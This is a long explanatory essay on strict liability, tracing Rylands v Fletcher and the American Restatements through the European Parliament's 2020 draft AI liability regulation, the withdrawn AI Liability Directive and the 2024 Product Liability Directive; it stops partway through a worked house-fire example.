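# Strict liability for high-risk AI: European legislation and the rule in Rylands v Fletcher

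## What does the rule in Rylands v Fletcher require?

Under the rule in *Rylands v Fletcher*, a person who keeps a dangerous thing on land must pay for the damage if the thing escapes, even if that person took every reasonable care. The rule is part of English tort law, the law of compensation for civil wrongs. English judges laid it down in the 1860s, after a mill reservoir flooded a coal mine, and courts across the common-law world have argued about its scope ever since. The debate matters now because in October 2020 the European Parliament asked for a statute that would impose comparable liability on operators of what it called high-risk AI systems.

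Most of tort law is fault-based: defendants are liable only if they intended the harm or failed to take due care. Strict liability requires no proof of carelessness. Suppose a driver has just had the brakes serviced, but a hidden flaw in the metal makes them fail and the car rolls through a neighbour's garden wall. Under fault-based liability the neighbour pays for the wall, since the driver did nothing wrong, whereas under strict liability the driver pays because the driver's car knocked it down.

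### The reservoir and the rule

Lord Cairns set out the facts in the House of Lords' 1868 judgment in *Rylands v Fletcher*. John Rylands and Jehu Horrocks left the building of a reservoir for their mill to an engineer and a contractor. Under the site were five old vertical mine shafts, blocked with soil and rubbish, which led down to forgotten horizontal workings. Thomas Fletcher, digging coal nearby, had already broken through into these workings. When the reservoir filled, the weight of the water burst through the blocked shafts, and the water ran along the old workings into Fletcher's mine.

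The mill owners had not been careless, but their contractors had, because they noticed the filled shafts and did not take proper precautions. As Paterson points out in *Rylands v Fletcher into Negligence* (1994), the courts did not yet hold employers liable for the negligence of independent contractors, so an ordinary negligence claim against Rylands failed. The first court to consider the point ruled against Fletcher by a majority, but the Court of Exchequer Chamber unanimously reversed that ruling on appeal in 1866.

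The starting point is still the formula in Blackburn J's judgment. Someone who, for his own purposes, brings onto his land and stores there a thing "likely to do mischief if it escapes" has to confine it "at his peril". If it escapes, he is liable for all the damage that naturally follows, unless he can establish an excuse. Blackburn J thought this was old law, and gave the examples of a neighbour's cattle eating the corn, filth from a privy seeping into a cellar, and fumes from an alkali works.

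The House of Lords, then the highest court in the country, agreed with Blackburn J two years later, and Lord Cairns added a distinction. If water had gathered through "natural" use of the land and flowed downhill into the mine, Fletcher could not have complained. Rylands was liable because he had put the land to a "non-natural use", bringing in water that would not otherwise have been there. Lord Cairns may have meant no more by this than Blackburn J did. In 1913, however, Lord Moulton in *Rickards v Lothian* read the phrase as requiring a special use that brings increased danger to others, rather than the ordinary use of land, and later courts followed him.

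The judges were so ready to find for Fletcher partly because of when the case was heard. In the House of Lords' *Transco Plc v. Stockport Metropolitan Borough Council* (2003), Lord Hoffmann drew on the historian Brian Simpson to connect the decision with public alarm about dams. In March 1864, while the case was going through the courts, the Bradfield Reservoir near Sheffield burst and killed about 250 people. Some judges of the time also held that a business should bear the cost of the risks it creates, but most did not. Lord Hoffmann called *Rylands* an isolated victory for the first group, and the later cases support his view.

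### How later courts narrowed it

The rule requires something to escape from land that the defendant occupies or controls to somewhere outside it. The House of Lords applied this requirement in *Read v. J. Lyons & Co., Ltd* (1946, usually cited as 1947). The wartime government had drafted Mrs Read to inspect shells at a munitions factory run by J. Lyons & Co. In August 1942 a shell exploded there, killing one man and injuring her and others. She did not allege negligence, but argued that anyone who makes high explosives should be liable for explosions, which would have widened the rule. The trial judge agreed with her, as the law review note *Torts-Strict Liability* (1947) records, but the Court of Appeal did not. The House of Lords also rejected her claim, because she was inside the factory when she was injured. A householder across the road whose windows were broken by the explosion might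 have had a claim.

The next requirement, foreseeability, comes from the House of Lords' decision in *Cambridge Water Company v. Eastern Counties Leather Plc* (1993, reported in 1994). A tannery at Sawston degreased pelts with a solvent, perchloroethene, and until 1976 its workers regularly spilled a little on the concrete floor as they poured it from drums into the machines. At least 3,200 litres seeped through the floor and sank some 50 metres into the chalk, where it collected in pools. It dissolved slowly into groundwater that moved about 8 metres a day towards a borehole 1.3 miles away. The water company bought the borehole in 1976 and learned of the solvent in 1983. Nobody ever held the water to be dangerous, but under new standards the company could not lawfully sell it, and developing another source cost nearly £1 million.

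The tannery won because Lord Goff, with whom the other judges agreed, held that a defendant under the rule is liable only for damage of a type that he could reasonably have foreseen. Before 1976 a sensible supervisor at the tannery would have expected spilled solvent to evaporate, and could have foreseen only that somebody might be overcome by the fumes. Liability remains strict in a more limited sense, because taking all due care to prevent the escape is no defence where the type of damage was foreseeable. UK Human Rights Blog's *Leaky sandboxes and bursting reservoirs* (2026) explains that the claimant must show that the kind of harm was foreseeable, but not that the mechanism was.

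Lord Goff made two other points that matter for later cases. Solvent was still seeping out during the litigation, when the tannery knew what harm it could do. He thought this made no difference, because the solvent had passed beyond the tannery's control before anyone could have foreseen the harm. He also said that being common in the trade and providing local jobs did not make the tannery's use of its land natural, and he called storing chemicals in quantity "an almost classic case of non-natural use". The tannery would have lost if the type of damage had been foreseeable.

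In *Transco*, a three-inch pipe supplied water to an 11-storey block of 66 flats owned by Stockport council. In 1992 the pipe cracked, without negligence by the council, and leaked unnoticed for a long time. The water soaked an old landfill, then brought down part of a railway embankment and left 27 metres of high-pressure gas main unsupported. Transco, which owned the main, spent £93,681 on making it safe and sued the council to recover the money.

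Transco lost, and the House of Lords restated the rule. Lord Bingham held that the thing must be one that the defendant recognised, or ought to have recognised, as posing "an exceptionally high risk" if it escaped, however unlikely the escape, and that the use of the land must be extraordinary and unusual for its time and place. Piping water to flats met neither requirement. Because the rule is a branch of private nuisance, the tort that protects the use and enjoyment of land, the claimant must also have an interest in land that has suffered, and cannot recover for death or personal injury. The House did not need to decide the point about injury, since Transco had not claimed for any, and courts in the 1930s had awarded damages for personal injury under the rule. But Lord Hoffmann regarded the question as settled, and Lord Hobhouse also put personal injury outside the rule.

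Lord Hoffmann and Lord Hobhouse disagreed about insurance. Lord Hoffmann suggested asking whether the claimant could reasonably have been expected to insure against the damage; if so, the use was probably not "non-natural". Lord Hobhouse thought this unsound because premiums cost money, some risks cannot be insured at a sensible price, and the person who creates and controls a risk should pay to insure it. Lord Hobhouse's view seems better, at least if the rule is about who should bear a risk, since the existence of insurance does not settle whose policy should pay.

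Little was left of the rule by 2003, when Lord Hoffmann remarked that counsel could not find one reported case since the Second World War in which a claimant had succeeded under it. The High Court of Australia had already abandoned the rule in *Burnie Port Authority v General Jones* (1994). A contractor was welding close to cartons of insulating material that burned fiercely once alight, and the fire spread to cold stores and ruined a company's frozen vegetables. Paterson reports that the court held, by five judges to two, that negligence had absorbed the Rylands rule. The majority instead placed a "non-delegable" duty on occupiers, who must ensure that any contractor they let do dangerous work on the premises takes care. The greater the danger, the more care is required, up to something close to a guarantee of safety. The port authority was therefore liable in negligence. The two dissenters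 wanted to keep the old rule and would have found the authority not liable.

The House of Lords in *Transco* declined to follow the Australian High Court in absorbing the rule into negligence. Lord Bingham thought liability without fault was still just for a small class of disasters, and he did not want to upset statutes that Parliament had drafted on the assumption that the rule existed. Lord Walker's objection was more practical. Even where a negligence claim would eventually succeed, the claimant has to prove negligence, perhaps against a powerful company, whereas under strict liability the defendant has to prove a defence.

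### The defences

Blackburn J recognised the claimant's own default as a defence and said that act of God was "perhaps" another. An act of God is a natural event so exceptional that no reasonable foresight could have guarded against it, such as the extraordinary rainstorm in *Nichols v Marsland* (1876). One judge in 1871 was willing to apply the term to a rat gnawing through a gutter box, but Lord Hobhouse rejected this as a misuse of the idea.

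The act of a stranger is also a defence. In *Rickards v Lothian*, someone blocked a washbasin on an upper floor and left the tap running, and the occupier was not liable for the stock ruined below. Consent, express or implied, is another defence, and it applies against a tenant who shares the benefit of the plumbing that later leaks.

Statutory authority probably narrows the rule most. Where Parliament has authorised the works, the operator is liable only for negligence unless the statute provides otherwise. Waterworks companies escaped liability on this ground in the nineteenth century. The Bradfield Reservoir was itself built under statutory powers, so the landowners it flooded would have had to prove negligence. Lord Hoffmann concluded that the rule will usually not apply to really high-risk activities, and that it is "not particularly strict" where it does apply, because it excludes liability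 for the most common causes of escape, vandalism and freak weather.

### The American branch

American courts developed the same idea in the direction Mrs Read had wanted. The American Law Institute, a private body of judges, practitioners and professors, summarises the case law in its Restatement of Torts. Courts are free to ignore a Restatement, though they often adopt its wording. Under the first edition, as Chan-Wei explains in *A Thing Less Likely to Do Mischief*, an activity was "ultrahazardous" if it necessarily involved a risk of serious harm that the utmost care could not eliminate and was not a matter of common usage.

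The Second Restatement (1977) changed the name to "abnormally dangerous activity". Its section 519 makes whoever carries on such an activity liable for harm to people, land or goods despite the utmost care, provided the harm is of the kind that made the activity abnormally dangerous. There is no need for an escape from land, and personal injury counts. Section 520 lists six factors for deciding which activities qualify:

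- a high degree of risk of some harm to others;
- the likelihood that the harm will be great;
- the inability to eliminate the risk by reasonable care;
- the extent to which the activity is not a matter of common usage;
- the inappropriateness of the activity to the place where it goes on;
- the extent to which its dangers outweigh its value to the community.

A court weighs these factors together, and an activity need not satisfy all six. That makes the test flexible but its outcome hard to predict. The last factor is also awkward because it may excuse an activity for being useful, however dangerous it is to the neighbours. Lord Moulton's version of the English rule had a similar exception for uses that serve "the general benefit of the community". In *Transco*, Lord Bingham found that exception of little help, and Lord Walker doubted that judges could sensibly weigh the benefit against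 the danger.

The Third Restatement (2010) went back to two conditions. Under section 20, an activity is abnormally dangerous if it creates a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone involved takes reasonable care, and if it is not in common usage. Blasting with explosives meets both conditions, but driving is in common usage and so does not qualify, even though it kills many people. The word "foreseeable" brings the test closer to *Cambridge Water*. Lord Goff had already read section 519 as confined to activities whose danger would be obvious to any reasonable person.

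"Common usage" remains the weak point, because an activity is no safer for being common or seeming ordinary. Chan-Wei observes that blasting may be common in a mining town, and that people who live beside a nuclear power station may come to think of it as ordinary.

### Lord Goff's case for legislation

Counsel's argument in *Cambridge Water* gave Lord Goff the chance to adopt the American position, a general principle of strict liability for especially dangerous activities. He saw its attraction, since a dangerous business would treat the damage it causes as an overhead instead of leaving the loss with the people harmed, but he declined to adopt it. *Read v Lyons* was an obstacle, because a general principle would have to protect everyone the activity hurts, whether on or off the premises. In 1970 the Law Commission, the body that advises on law reform, had also considered a general category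 of "especially dangerous" activities and expressed serious misgivings about how uncertain it would be in practice. Lord Goff reasoned that if the Commission would not recommend such a test even to Parliament, judges should be even more reluctant to create one.

Lord Goff thought that, as a general rule, Parliament should impose strict liability for "operations of high risk". A statute can identify the activities it covers, so that those who carry them on "can know where they stand", and it can set out exactly when liability arises and how far it extends. He also noted that legislators at home and abroad were already working on pollution, and that the liability schemes then under discussion did not cover pollution that predated them. He therefore thought it would be odd for a common-law rule to make the tannery liable for spills before 1976.

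Parliament had already done this for particular hazards. The Nuclear Installations Act 1965 makes the operator of a licensed nuclear site liable for injury and damage from nuclear matter without proof of carelessness. Other statutes cover waste and damage by aircraft. Section 209 of the Water Industry Act 1991, which Lord Hoffmann quoted, is far stricter than the Rylands rule. It makes a water company liable for loss when water escapes from its pipes "however caused", with no exception for vandals or storms. The section also excludes claims by gas suppliers, who must insure themselves, so Transco would have recovered nothing even if a water company's high-pressure main had washed out its embankment. Whether or not the exclusion is fair, a gas company can read it in advance and buy insurance.

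Chan-Wei objects that no list of ultrahazardous activities can be complete, and would have the courts keep a general definition in reserve. Lord Hoffmann raised the possibility that a statute on a particular kind of escape might be read as a complete code, which would exclude the Rylands rule from that field. Where Parliament has not legislated, an injured person has to prove negligence or bring the claim within the rule as the judges have narrowed it. Someone with a broken leg but no damage to land has to prove negligence.

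## What would the European Parliament's 2020 proposal have done?

The European Parliament's *Civil liability regime for artificial intelligence* (2020) requested the kind of statute that Lord Goff preferred to a judge-made rule. Parliament adopted the resolution, with a draft regulation annexed, on 20 October 2020 by 626 votes to 25, with 40 abstentions. Parliament cannot introduce EU legislation itself, so it could only ask the European Commission, the EU's executive, to propose a law. The Commission later proposed something different, and the draft regulation never became law.

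### The car-owner analogy

Parliament first took up the subject in 2017, when it suggested "electronic personality" for the most advanced robots, so that the robot itself could be liable. The idea met heavy criticism throughout Europe and went no further (Ada Lovelace Institute, 2022). In 2018 the Commission set up the Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies, whose report, *Liability for Artificial Intelligence and other emerging digital technologies* (2019), became the main source for the 2020 draft. The experts saw no need for electronic persons. If a self-driving car were itself liable, somebody would have to pay its insurance premiums or give it money to pay damages. Victims whom the car could not pay in full would still sue the person who benefits from it.

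The experts recommended strict liability for technology that may typically cause significant harm, which for the time being meant mainly machines that move around in public places. In one of their examples, the sensors of a transport robot fail, and the robot leaves its path, drives out of the factory and hits a passer-by. They thought the passer-by should be able to claim from the factory without proving that anyone was careless. The accident is almost a Rylands escape, but the English rule does not cover personal injury. The experts reasoned that most countries already impose strict liability for comparable dangers such as cars, and that people exposed to similar dangers deserve similar protection. They did not treat novelty as a reason for strict liability.

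Parliament followed this reasoning. It held that operators should be liable because they control a risk, as a car's owner does. The owner may be unable to prevent a particular brake failure, but does decide to put the car on the road. Rapporteur Axel Voss's earlier draft for the Legal Affairs Committee, *Civil liability regime for artificial intelligence* (2020), likened the operator to the owner of "a car or pet", but the adopted text kept only the car.

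Parliament's other reason was that fault can be hard to prove. A pedestrian hit by a machine in a public square has no contract with whoever runs it and may not have known it was there. To establish fault, the pedestrian would have to trace the accident to a piece of code, an input or a set of data, which Parliament thought could be extremely expensive or even impossible.

### Frontend and backend operators

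Under Article 3 of the draft, the frontend operator is whoever exercises a degree of control over a risk connected with the system's operation and benefits from that operation. The backend operator continuously defines the features of the technology and provides data and essential support. The expert group, which devised the two terms, illustrated them with a privately owned self-driving car. The owner, who decides when and where to drive, is the frontend operator. The company that keeps updating the maps and driving software is the backend operator.

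The expert group would have made only one operator strictly liable, whichever had more control over the risk. Voss would have left out the backend operator and treated it like a manufacturer. Article 11 of the adopted draft makes all the operators jointly and severally liable, so the victim can collect the whole sum from any of them. An operator who has paid the victim in full can recover a share from the others, in proportion to the control each had, and can also pursue the manufacturer if the system was defective. This is the best of the three solutions for the victim, who does not have to find out how two companies divided control.

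The experts debated whether the manufacturer would be a better defendant than either operator. Human error used to cause most road accidents, but with self-driving cars most will come from malfunctioning technology, which the manufacturer is best placed to prevent. Against this, they noted that the owner still chooses when, where and why to use the car, and that a strictly liable manufacturer would pass the cost of insurance on to owners in the price. The last argument is weak, since it shows only that owners would bear the cost either way. A better argument for Parliament's approach is that the backend operator is often the manufacturer, and the proposal covered backend operators too.

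The proposal would have made manufacturers strictly liable only in some cases. Zech (2022), in *The European Parliament proposal for a regulation on liability*, observes that the draft does not conclusively settle their responsibility, and Article 11 supports this. If a carmaker sells a self-driving car and keeps updating its software, the buyer is the frontend operator. The carmaker is a backend operator but also a producer, so the Product Liability Directive of 1985 applies to it instead of the regulation, and an injured pedestrian who sues it must prove that the car was defective. If the carmaker runs the same car in its own taxi fleet, it is the only operator, the regulation prevails, and the pedestrian need not prove a defect. In defence of the draft, the pedestrian in the first case can still claim from the buyer, who must be insured, and the buyer's insurer can then sue the carmaker.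 The insurer would then have to prove the defect, and it can better afford the engineers needed to do so.

*AI and Civil Liability*, a commentary written for the AI-Regulation Chair, also objects that a backend operator must apparently meet every part of the definition, including providing data. A company that designs a system but buys its data from a broker might then escape liability as a backend operator. A court could hold that a company "provides" data whether it collected or bought them. But it would have been simpler to keep the expert group's earlier definition, which did not mention data.

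### Strict liability and presumed fault

Article 4 makes the operator of a high-risk AI system strictly liable for any harm the system causes. "High risk" means a significant potential for an autonomous system to cause harm in a way that is "random and goes beyond what can reasonably be expected". How significant the potential is depends on the severity and likelihood of the harm, the system's degree of autonomy, and how and where people use it. According to the recitals, the numbered reasons that precede the articles of an EU law, the harm is "random" if nobody can identify most of the people the system might hurt when it starts up, such as those on a public square or in a neighbouring house. Surgery is different because the patient is known and has usually consented. The tannery in *Cambridge Water* escaped liability because the harm was unforeseeable, but the draft regulation treats unpredictability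 as part of the reason for holding the operator liable.

Unlike the rule in Rylands v Fletcher, the proposal would not have required anything to escape from land. It would have covered harm to life, health, physical integrity or property. Parliament added significant immaterial harm that results in a verifiable economic loss, although Voss had excluded immaterial harm.

Operators could not have avoided liability by showing that they took due care or by arguing that the system acted on its own. *Liability for Artificial Intelligence* (Wagner, 2021) describes autonomous systems as making decisions that their software does not fully determine. If the second argument had been allowed, operators could always have used it, and the regulation would have had little effect. The only general defence would have been force majeure, meaning an extraordinary outside event, though the draft does not define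 the term.

At common law the act of a stranger is a defence, but Article 4 does not mention hackers, so the operator of a hacked drone would have to persuade a court that the hacking was force majeure. That argument would probably fail. Article 8 makes even the operator of an ordinary, unlisted system pay for harm caused by a third party's interference if the third party has no money or nobody can trace them, and it would be odd to treat the operators of dangerous systems more leniently.

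Under Article 10, victims who contributed to the accident recover less, and those solely to blame recover nothing. Voss would also have refused compensation to victims who were mainly to blame. Either side may use the system's data as evidence. Contract terms that limit the victim's rights under the regulation are void, and victims have 30 years to claim for personal injury.

Article 8 covers every system that is not on the list of high-risk systems. Parliament called liability under this article fault-based, but the operator has to disprove fault. One defence is to prove that the system was switched on without the operator's knowledge, despite all reasonable precautions. The other requires proof of four things: that the operator chose a suitable system for the task, put it into operation properly, monitored it and regularly installed all available updates. If an unlisted stock-taking robot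 knocks over a customer, the shop needs records of all four to use the second defence. The recitals make these things easier to prove, so a well-organised business would often escape liability. Courts would presume, for instance, that an operator who picked a certified system had chosen with due care, and that one who had installed all the manufacturer's updates had maintained the system properly.

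### The empty list

Which of these two regimes applies depends on whether an AI system is listed in an annex. Article 4 provides for the annex to name every high-risk system and the sectors where people use it, and paragraph 20 of the resolution leaves everything else to presumed fault. The annex to the adopted text contains only an ellipsis in square brackets, so nobody would have been strictly liable under the regulation if it had come into force in that form.

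Voss had proposed five entries:

- unmanned aircraft;
- vehicles at automation levels 4 and 5, which can drive without a human ready to take over;
- autonomous traffic management systems;
- autonomous robots;
- autonomous devices for cleaning public places.

*Strict liability rules for high-risk Artificial Intelligence systems* (2020), an announcement by Voss's party group, the EPP, gave self-driving cars and parcel-delivery drones as typical cases. The entry "autonomous robots" is much vaguer than the others and could cover anything from a robot hospital porter to a toy. Voss seems to have been aware of this, because a footnote asks for the level of detail found in the EU's vehicle approval rules.

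The Commission was to review the list at least every six months, with advice from a standing committee of national experts and stakeholders, and could amend it without new legislation. An amendment would take effect six months after its adoption. A new kind of machine introduced just after one review could therefore operate for about a year before strict liability applied to it, even if the Commission drafted the amendment immediately. Parliament wanted the risk assessment to begin alongside the product safety assessment, which would shorten the delay if the Commission kept up.

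Paragraph 21 of the resolution offered another remedy. An unlisted system that the Commission had not yet assessed would be subject to strict liability if it caused repeated incidents with serious harm. If the Commission then listed the system, the listing would apply retroactively from the first proven incident. None of this is in the draft articles, and recital 22 suggests only that member states could set up special funds for harm done by systems not yet classified. *AI and Civil Liability* also asks who would decide that incidents were "repeated", and whether two would be enough. Paragraph 21 may have been left out of the articles by oversight, but it would have been hard to turn into one, because operators would have learned only after an accident which liability rules applied to them.

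Bertolini and Episcopo (2021), in *The Expert Group's Report on Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, object to dividing AI by risk. They argue that operators cannot tell in advance whether their systems count as high-risk, because the Expert Group did not specify how severe or frequent the harm must be. A complete list would remove the uncertainty, they argue, but it would also make the definition superfluous. The objection that the definition would be superfluous does not quite hold against Parliament's draft. The Commission must take full account of the definition when it amends the list, so the definition restrains the Commission even if no judge ever applies it. A completed list also lets operators know whether strict liability applies to them, which neither Lord Bingham's "exceptionally high risk" nor the American "common usage" does.

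Their point about unlisted systems is harder to answer. "AI system" is such a broad term that a doctor who uses diagnostic software may not know whether it counts as AI, and so whether the law will presume the doctor at fault. A list of high-risk systems does not remove that uncertainty, but the uncertainty has smaller consequences because the doctor's liability depends on fault in either case.

Bertolini and Episcopo also criticise the experts' focus on machines that move about in public. A smart-home device can burn down a house with guests in it, and trading or diagnostic software can do severe harm without moving anything. Parliament's draft covers both physical and virtual operations, so the Commission could have listed such software. But most of Voss's entries were machines that move, and the recital about people on a public square also suggests that Parliament had such machines in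 mind. Inside Privacy's *European Parliament Study Recommends Strict Liability Regime for High-Risk AI Systems* reports that a July 2025 study for Parliament again called for strict liability, this time for the systems that the EU AI Act classes as high-risk, which is a different list.

### Insurance and the cap

Strict liability is of little use against an operator that cannot pay, so Article 4 also requires insurance. The frontend operator must insure the system's operation, and the backend operator must insure its services, each for the amounts payable under the regulation. Motor insurance was the model. Voss trusted insurers to develop suitable policies on their own, but Parliament was less confident because insurers had no past claims to calculate premiums from. It feared that the market would offer a single expensive policy for everyone and that operators would buy the cheapest cover.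 It asked the Commission to work with the industry, and it rejected a publicly funded scheme at EU level.

Article 5 limits what the operator pays to EUR 2 million for death or personal injury, and EUR 1 million for damage to property or immaterial harm. If one operation of one system harms several people and their claims together exceed the maximum, Article 5(2) reduces every payment in proportion.

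Suppose a delivery drone crashes into a crowd and injures ten people, each of whom has losses of EUR 600,000. The claims total EUR 6 million. The cap of EUR 2 million covers a third of that, so each person receives EUR 200,000 and bears the other EUR 400,000.

Recital 16 does not fit this result. In it, Parliament justified a much lower ceiling than the Product Liability Directive's on the ground that the regulation concerns the harm of "a single person" from a single operation, whereas the directive covers whole product lines. If each victim had a separate ceiling of EUR 2 million, none of the ten would reach it and the operator would pay the full EUR 6 million. But a recital cannot override an article, and Article 5(2) would have no effect without a combined maximum. The better reading therefore gives each victim EUR 200,000.

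The confusion seems to have arisen when Parliament amended Voss's draft. The draft set a total of EUR 10 million for death or injury to "one or several persons", with the same proportional reduction, and all ten victims would have been paid in full. Parliament cut the figure to EUR 2 million and changed the wording to "an affected person", which looks like a limit per victim, but it kept the reduction rule and its reference to "maximum total amounts". Article 6 also mistakenly puts compensation for non-fatal injuries under the ceiling for property damage, as Voss's draft did.

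*AI and Civil Liability* objects that any cap conflicts with the principle of full compensation, which Parliament itself endorsed in recital 5. It also finds that victims of a high-risk system can be worse off than victims of an ordinary one. For ordinary systems, Article 8 leaves the amount of compensation to national law, which is generous in France and Belgium. If the drone were not on the list, and national law set no cap, the ten victims would each receive EUR 600,000 unless the operator disproved fault. Ignoring legal costs, they would do better on average under presumed fault if the operator had more than a one-in-three chance of failing to disprove it, and the operator might then prefer to have its drone classed as high-risk.

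The best defence of the cap is that strict liability also protects victims when the operator was careful and Article 8 would give them nothing, and that insurers can price compulsory cover more easily when they know their maximum payout. This justifies limiting liability without fault, but not protecting a careless operator. The expert group had wanted victims to keep an ordinary fault-based claim alongside the strict one, but Article 2 of Parliament's draft, which preserves claims in contract, product liability and several other fields, does not mention negligence. The ten victims could claim the missing EUR 400,000 each from the drone's manufacturer if the drone was defective, but it is unclear whether they could claim it from a careless operator.

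## What did the EU adopt instead, and how strict is it?

The Commission responded to Parliament on 28 September 2022 with two proposals, neither of which would have made operators strictly liable. The AI Liability Directive would have helped victims prove fault, but the Commission withdrew it in October 2025. The other proposal became the 2024 Product Liability Directive, which makes manufacturers strictly liable for defective products, including software. A directive takes effect through member states' national laws, whereas the regulation Parliament wanted would have applied directly.

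### Fault, with help on proof

The European Commission's *AI Liability Directive* (2022) would have left national fault-based liability in place, so someone hurt by an AI system would still have had to show that a person or company had failed to take due care. The Commission agreed with Parliament that proving this could be prohibitively expensive when a system is complex and opaque, and it offered two kinds of help.

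Article 3 would have let a court order the provider or user of a high-risk AI system, as defined in the EU AI Act (the EU's 2024 safety law for AI), to disclose evidence about the system. Victims would have needed only a plausible claim, and they could have applied before suing if the provider or user had already refused to give them the evidence. If a defendant disobeyed the order, the court would have presumed the breach of duty of care that the evidence was meant to prove.

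Article 4 dealt with causation. A victim normally has to prove that the defendant's carelessness affected what the system did, and that what the system did caused the harm. The court would have presumed the first of these if it was reasonably likely. The victim would still have had to prove everything else, including the carelessness, and would have got nothing from a defendant who had been careful. Suppose a company lets a cleaning robot work outside the area that its instructions allow, and the robot runs into a pedestrian there. If the pedestrian proves the breach and the collision, the court presumes that the breach led to the robot's behaviour. The presumption would not apply if the company's only failing was a missing registration form, because the missing form would not have affected what the robot did.

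The proposal was also broad, since both companies and individuals could have used it in claims for any damage that national law recognises, including discrimination. But it did not cover harm done by a person who acted on an AI system's advice, because the Commission thought causation was no harder to prove in such cases than in others.

The Commission had considered adding strict liability and compulsory insurance for the riskiest uses. Consumer organisations, academics and members of the public supported strict liability in its consultation, while most businesses thought it disproportionate. The Commission decided to wait, partly because AI products that could endanger the general public were "not yet widely available on the market". That was a fair description of the market in 2022, but not a strong reason for delay, because Parliament's 2020 draft regulation would have applied strict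 liability to a list of AI systems, and the list could have stayed short until such products became common. Article 5 left the question to a review, due seven years after the directive entered into force.

### The withdrawal

Parliament's Legal Affairs Committee, with Voss again as rapporteur, suspended work on the proposal until the AI Act was in place. According to the European Parliament's history of the proposal, *AI liability directive*, Voss planned a draft report for June 2025 and a plenary vote for February 2026. But on 11 February 2025 the Commission listed the proposal for withdrawal. It said it foresaw no agreement and would consider whether to present a revised proposal or try another approach, according to EAPIL's *European Commission Withdraws Proposals on Assignments of Claims and AI Liability*. The Commission formally withdrew the proposal on 6 October 2025. Some members of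 the Legal Affairs Committee wanted to challenge the withdrawal in court, but Digital Policy Alert's *European Parliament’s Legal Affairs Committee rejected proposal for legal action* records that the committee voted against this on 3 December.

Not everyone accepted the official reason. Supporters of the directive blamed pressure from the technology industry, according to Bird & Bird's *Proposed EU AI liability rules withdrawn*, and Voss warned of a "Wild West". Maastricht University's *The Withdrawal of the AI Liability Directive* also mentions pressure from large technology companies after the 2024 American election, but adds that the proposal had always been "on shaky ground" in Europe. The lack of agreement was real. The Internal Market Committee called the directive premature and unnecessary, and Voss's own group, the EPP, was among those that rejected it there. But this can hardly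 be the whole explanation, because the Commission gave up before Parliament had voted and while the Council, where national governments sit, was still in preliminary discussions. Poland, which then chaired the Council, had wanted to continue.

Some supporters of strict liability welcomed the proposal's withdrawal. Andrea Bertolini, one of the two critics of the 2019 expert report, wrote *Artificial Intelligence and Civil Liability* (July 2025), the study for Parliament that again called for strict liability. Bertolini would make a single operator answerable to the victim, and ranks keeping the Commission's text last of four options, below having no directive at all. Bertolini argues that victims had to prove so much before the presumption applied that it helped them little, that courts would soon have turned to more familiar national rules, and that adopting the text would have made a better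 law harder to pass later.

The single operator would be whoever controls the system and profits from it. The victim would not have to work out which of several companies caused the accident, and the one that paid could recover from the others. Bertolini also suggests that the law could refer instead to both the AI Act's "provider" (roughly, the company that supplies a system) and its "deployer" (roughly, the company that uses it), but that would bring back two defendants. Parliament's 2020 solution, under which the victim can collect the full amount from any operator, seems simpler.

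Liability came up again in Parliament on 22 October 2026, in a debate on global AI governance. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) describes how incidents involving AI agents, including OpenAI's, had raised the question of who is responsible for harm during testing. Socialists and Greens asked for a new liability act. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes the Maltese Socialist Alex Agius Saliba calling the withdrawal "a big mistake" and the Dutch Green Kim van Sparrentak saying that nobody calls an exploding phone charger innovative. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right member, replied that the AI Act already gave the EU a full rulebook.

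*European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad* (Soares, 2026) reports that Jozef Síkela, speaking for the Commission, blamed the Council's reluctance. He added that the AI Act and the new Product Liability Directive already covered some of the same issues. The centre-right was divided, since Voss wanted liability requirements as part of an international inspection regime. Brando Benifei, a Socialist who helped negotiate the AI Act, had already answered Kokalari's argument in an interview, saying that the Act's fines can punish a company but do not compensate anyone.

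The new directive treats the maker of defective software like the maker of a defective charger, which weakens Van Sparrentak's comparison. The demand that a liability act also cover testing and development is stronger, because under the directive a manufacturer is not liable if it proves that it neither placed the product on the market nor put it into service.

### A house fire under the 2024 directive

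The following example illustrates the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024). In January 2027 a woman buys a newly marketed heating controller, which learns when she is at home and runs her boiler accordingly. The manufacturer updates the controller's software over the internet. One night in 2029, a few hours after an update, the boiler overheats and starts a fire. The fire burns her, damages her house and destroys a laptop she uses for work and private life.

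The controller is a product, and Article 4 makes its software one too, whether the program runs on the device, in the cloud or as a subscription service (recital 13). An online service that the controller depends on to decide when to heat the house counts as a component. Information is not a product, so a website with bad advice about boilers falls outside the directive. So does free and open-source software that nobody supplies commercially. If the manufacturer built such software into the controller, the manufacturer, not the volunteers who wrote it, is liable for its defects.

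Article 5 gives the claim to natural persons, or to someone who takes over their rights, such as the insurer that paid for the repairs. A housing company that owned the building could not claim for its own loss. Article 6 then limits what the woman can recover. She can claim for her burns, any medically recognised psychological harm and the house. She can also claim for the laptop because she did not use it exclusively for work. She can recover the cost of restoring lost family photographs, but not work files. Compensation for pain depends on national law. She cannot recover the price of the controller. She can recover the price of the boiler if she bought the controller separately and connected it herself, but not if the boiler's manufacturer built it in.

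The woman would normally sue the manufacturer. If it is outside the EU, she can also sue the importer or the manufacturer's authorised representative. The shop that sold the controller is liable only if no such company in the EU can be identified and the shop fails to name one, or its own supplier, within a month of her request. Article 8 does not mention operators, so if she were a tenant and her landlord had installed the controller, the landlord would owe her nothing under the directive.

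She must next show that the controller was defective. Under Article 7, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. The court considers all the circumstances, including foreseeable use, the effect of other connected products, cybersecurity requirements and any ability to keep learning after sale. The test is what the public at large may expect, so a warning in the manual that the controller might overheat the boiler would not be enough to make it safe. A better version released the following month would not, by itself, prove that hers was defective.

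Article 10 leaves the burden of proving the defect, the damage and the connection between them on the claimant, but gives her considerable help. Once her claim is plausible, Article 9 obliges the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, such as its tests of the update. The court can protect trade secrets and can require the company to present technical material in a form that she can understand. It must presume a defect in any of three situations:

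- the manufacturer fails to disclose the evidence;
- the controller broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm;
- an obvious malfunction in ordinary use caused the damage.

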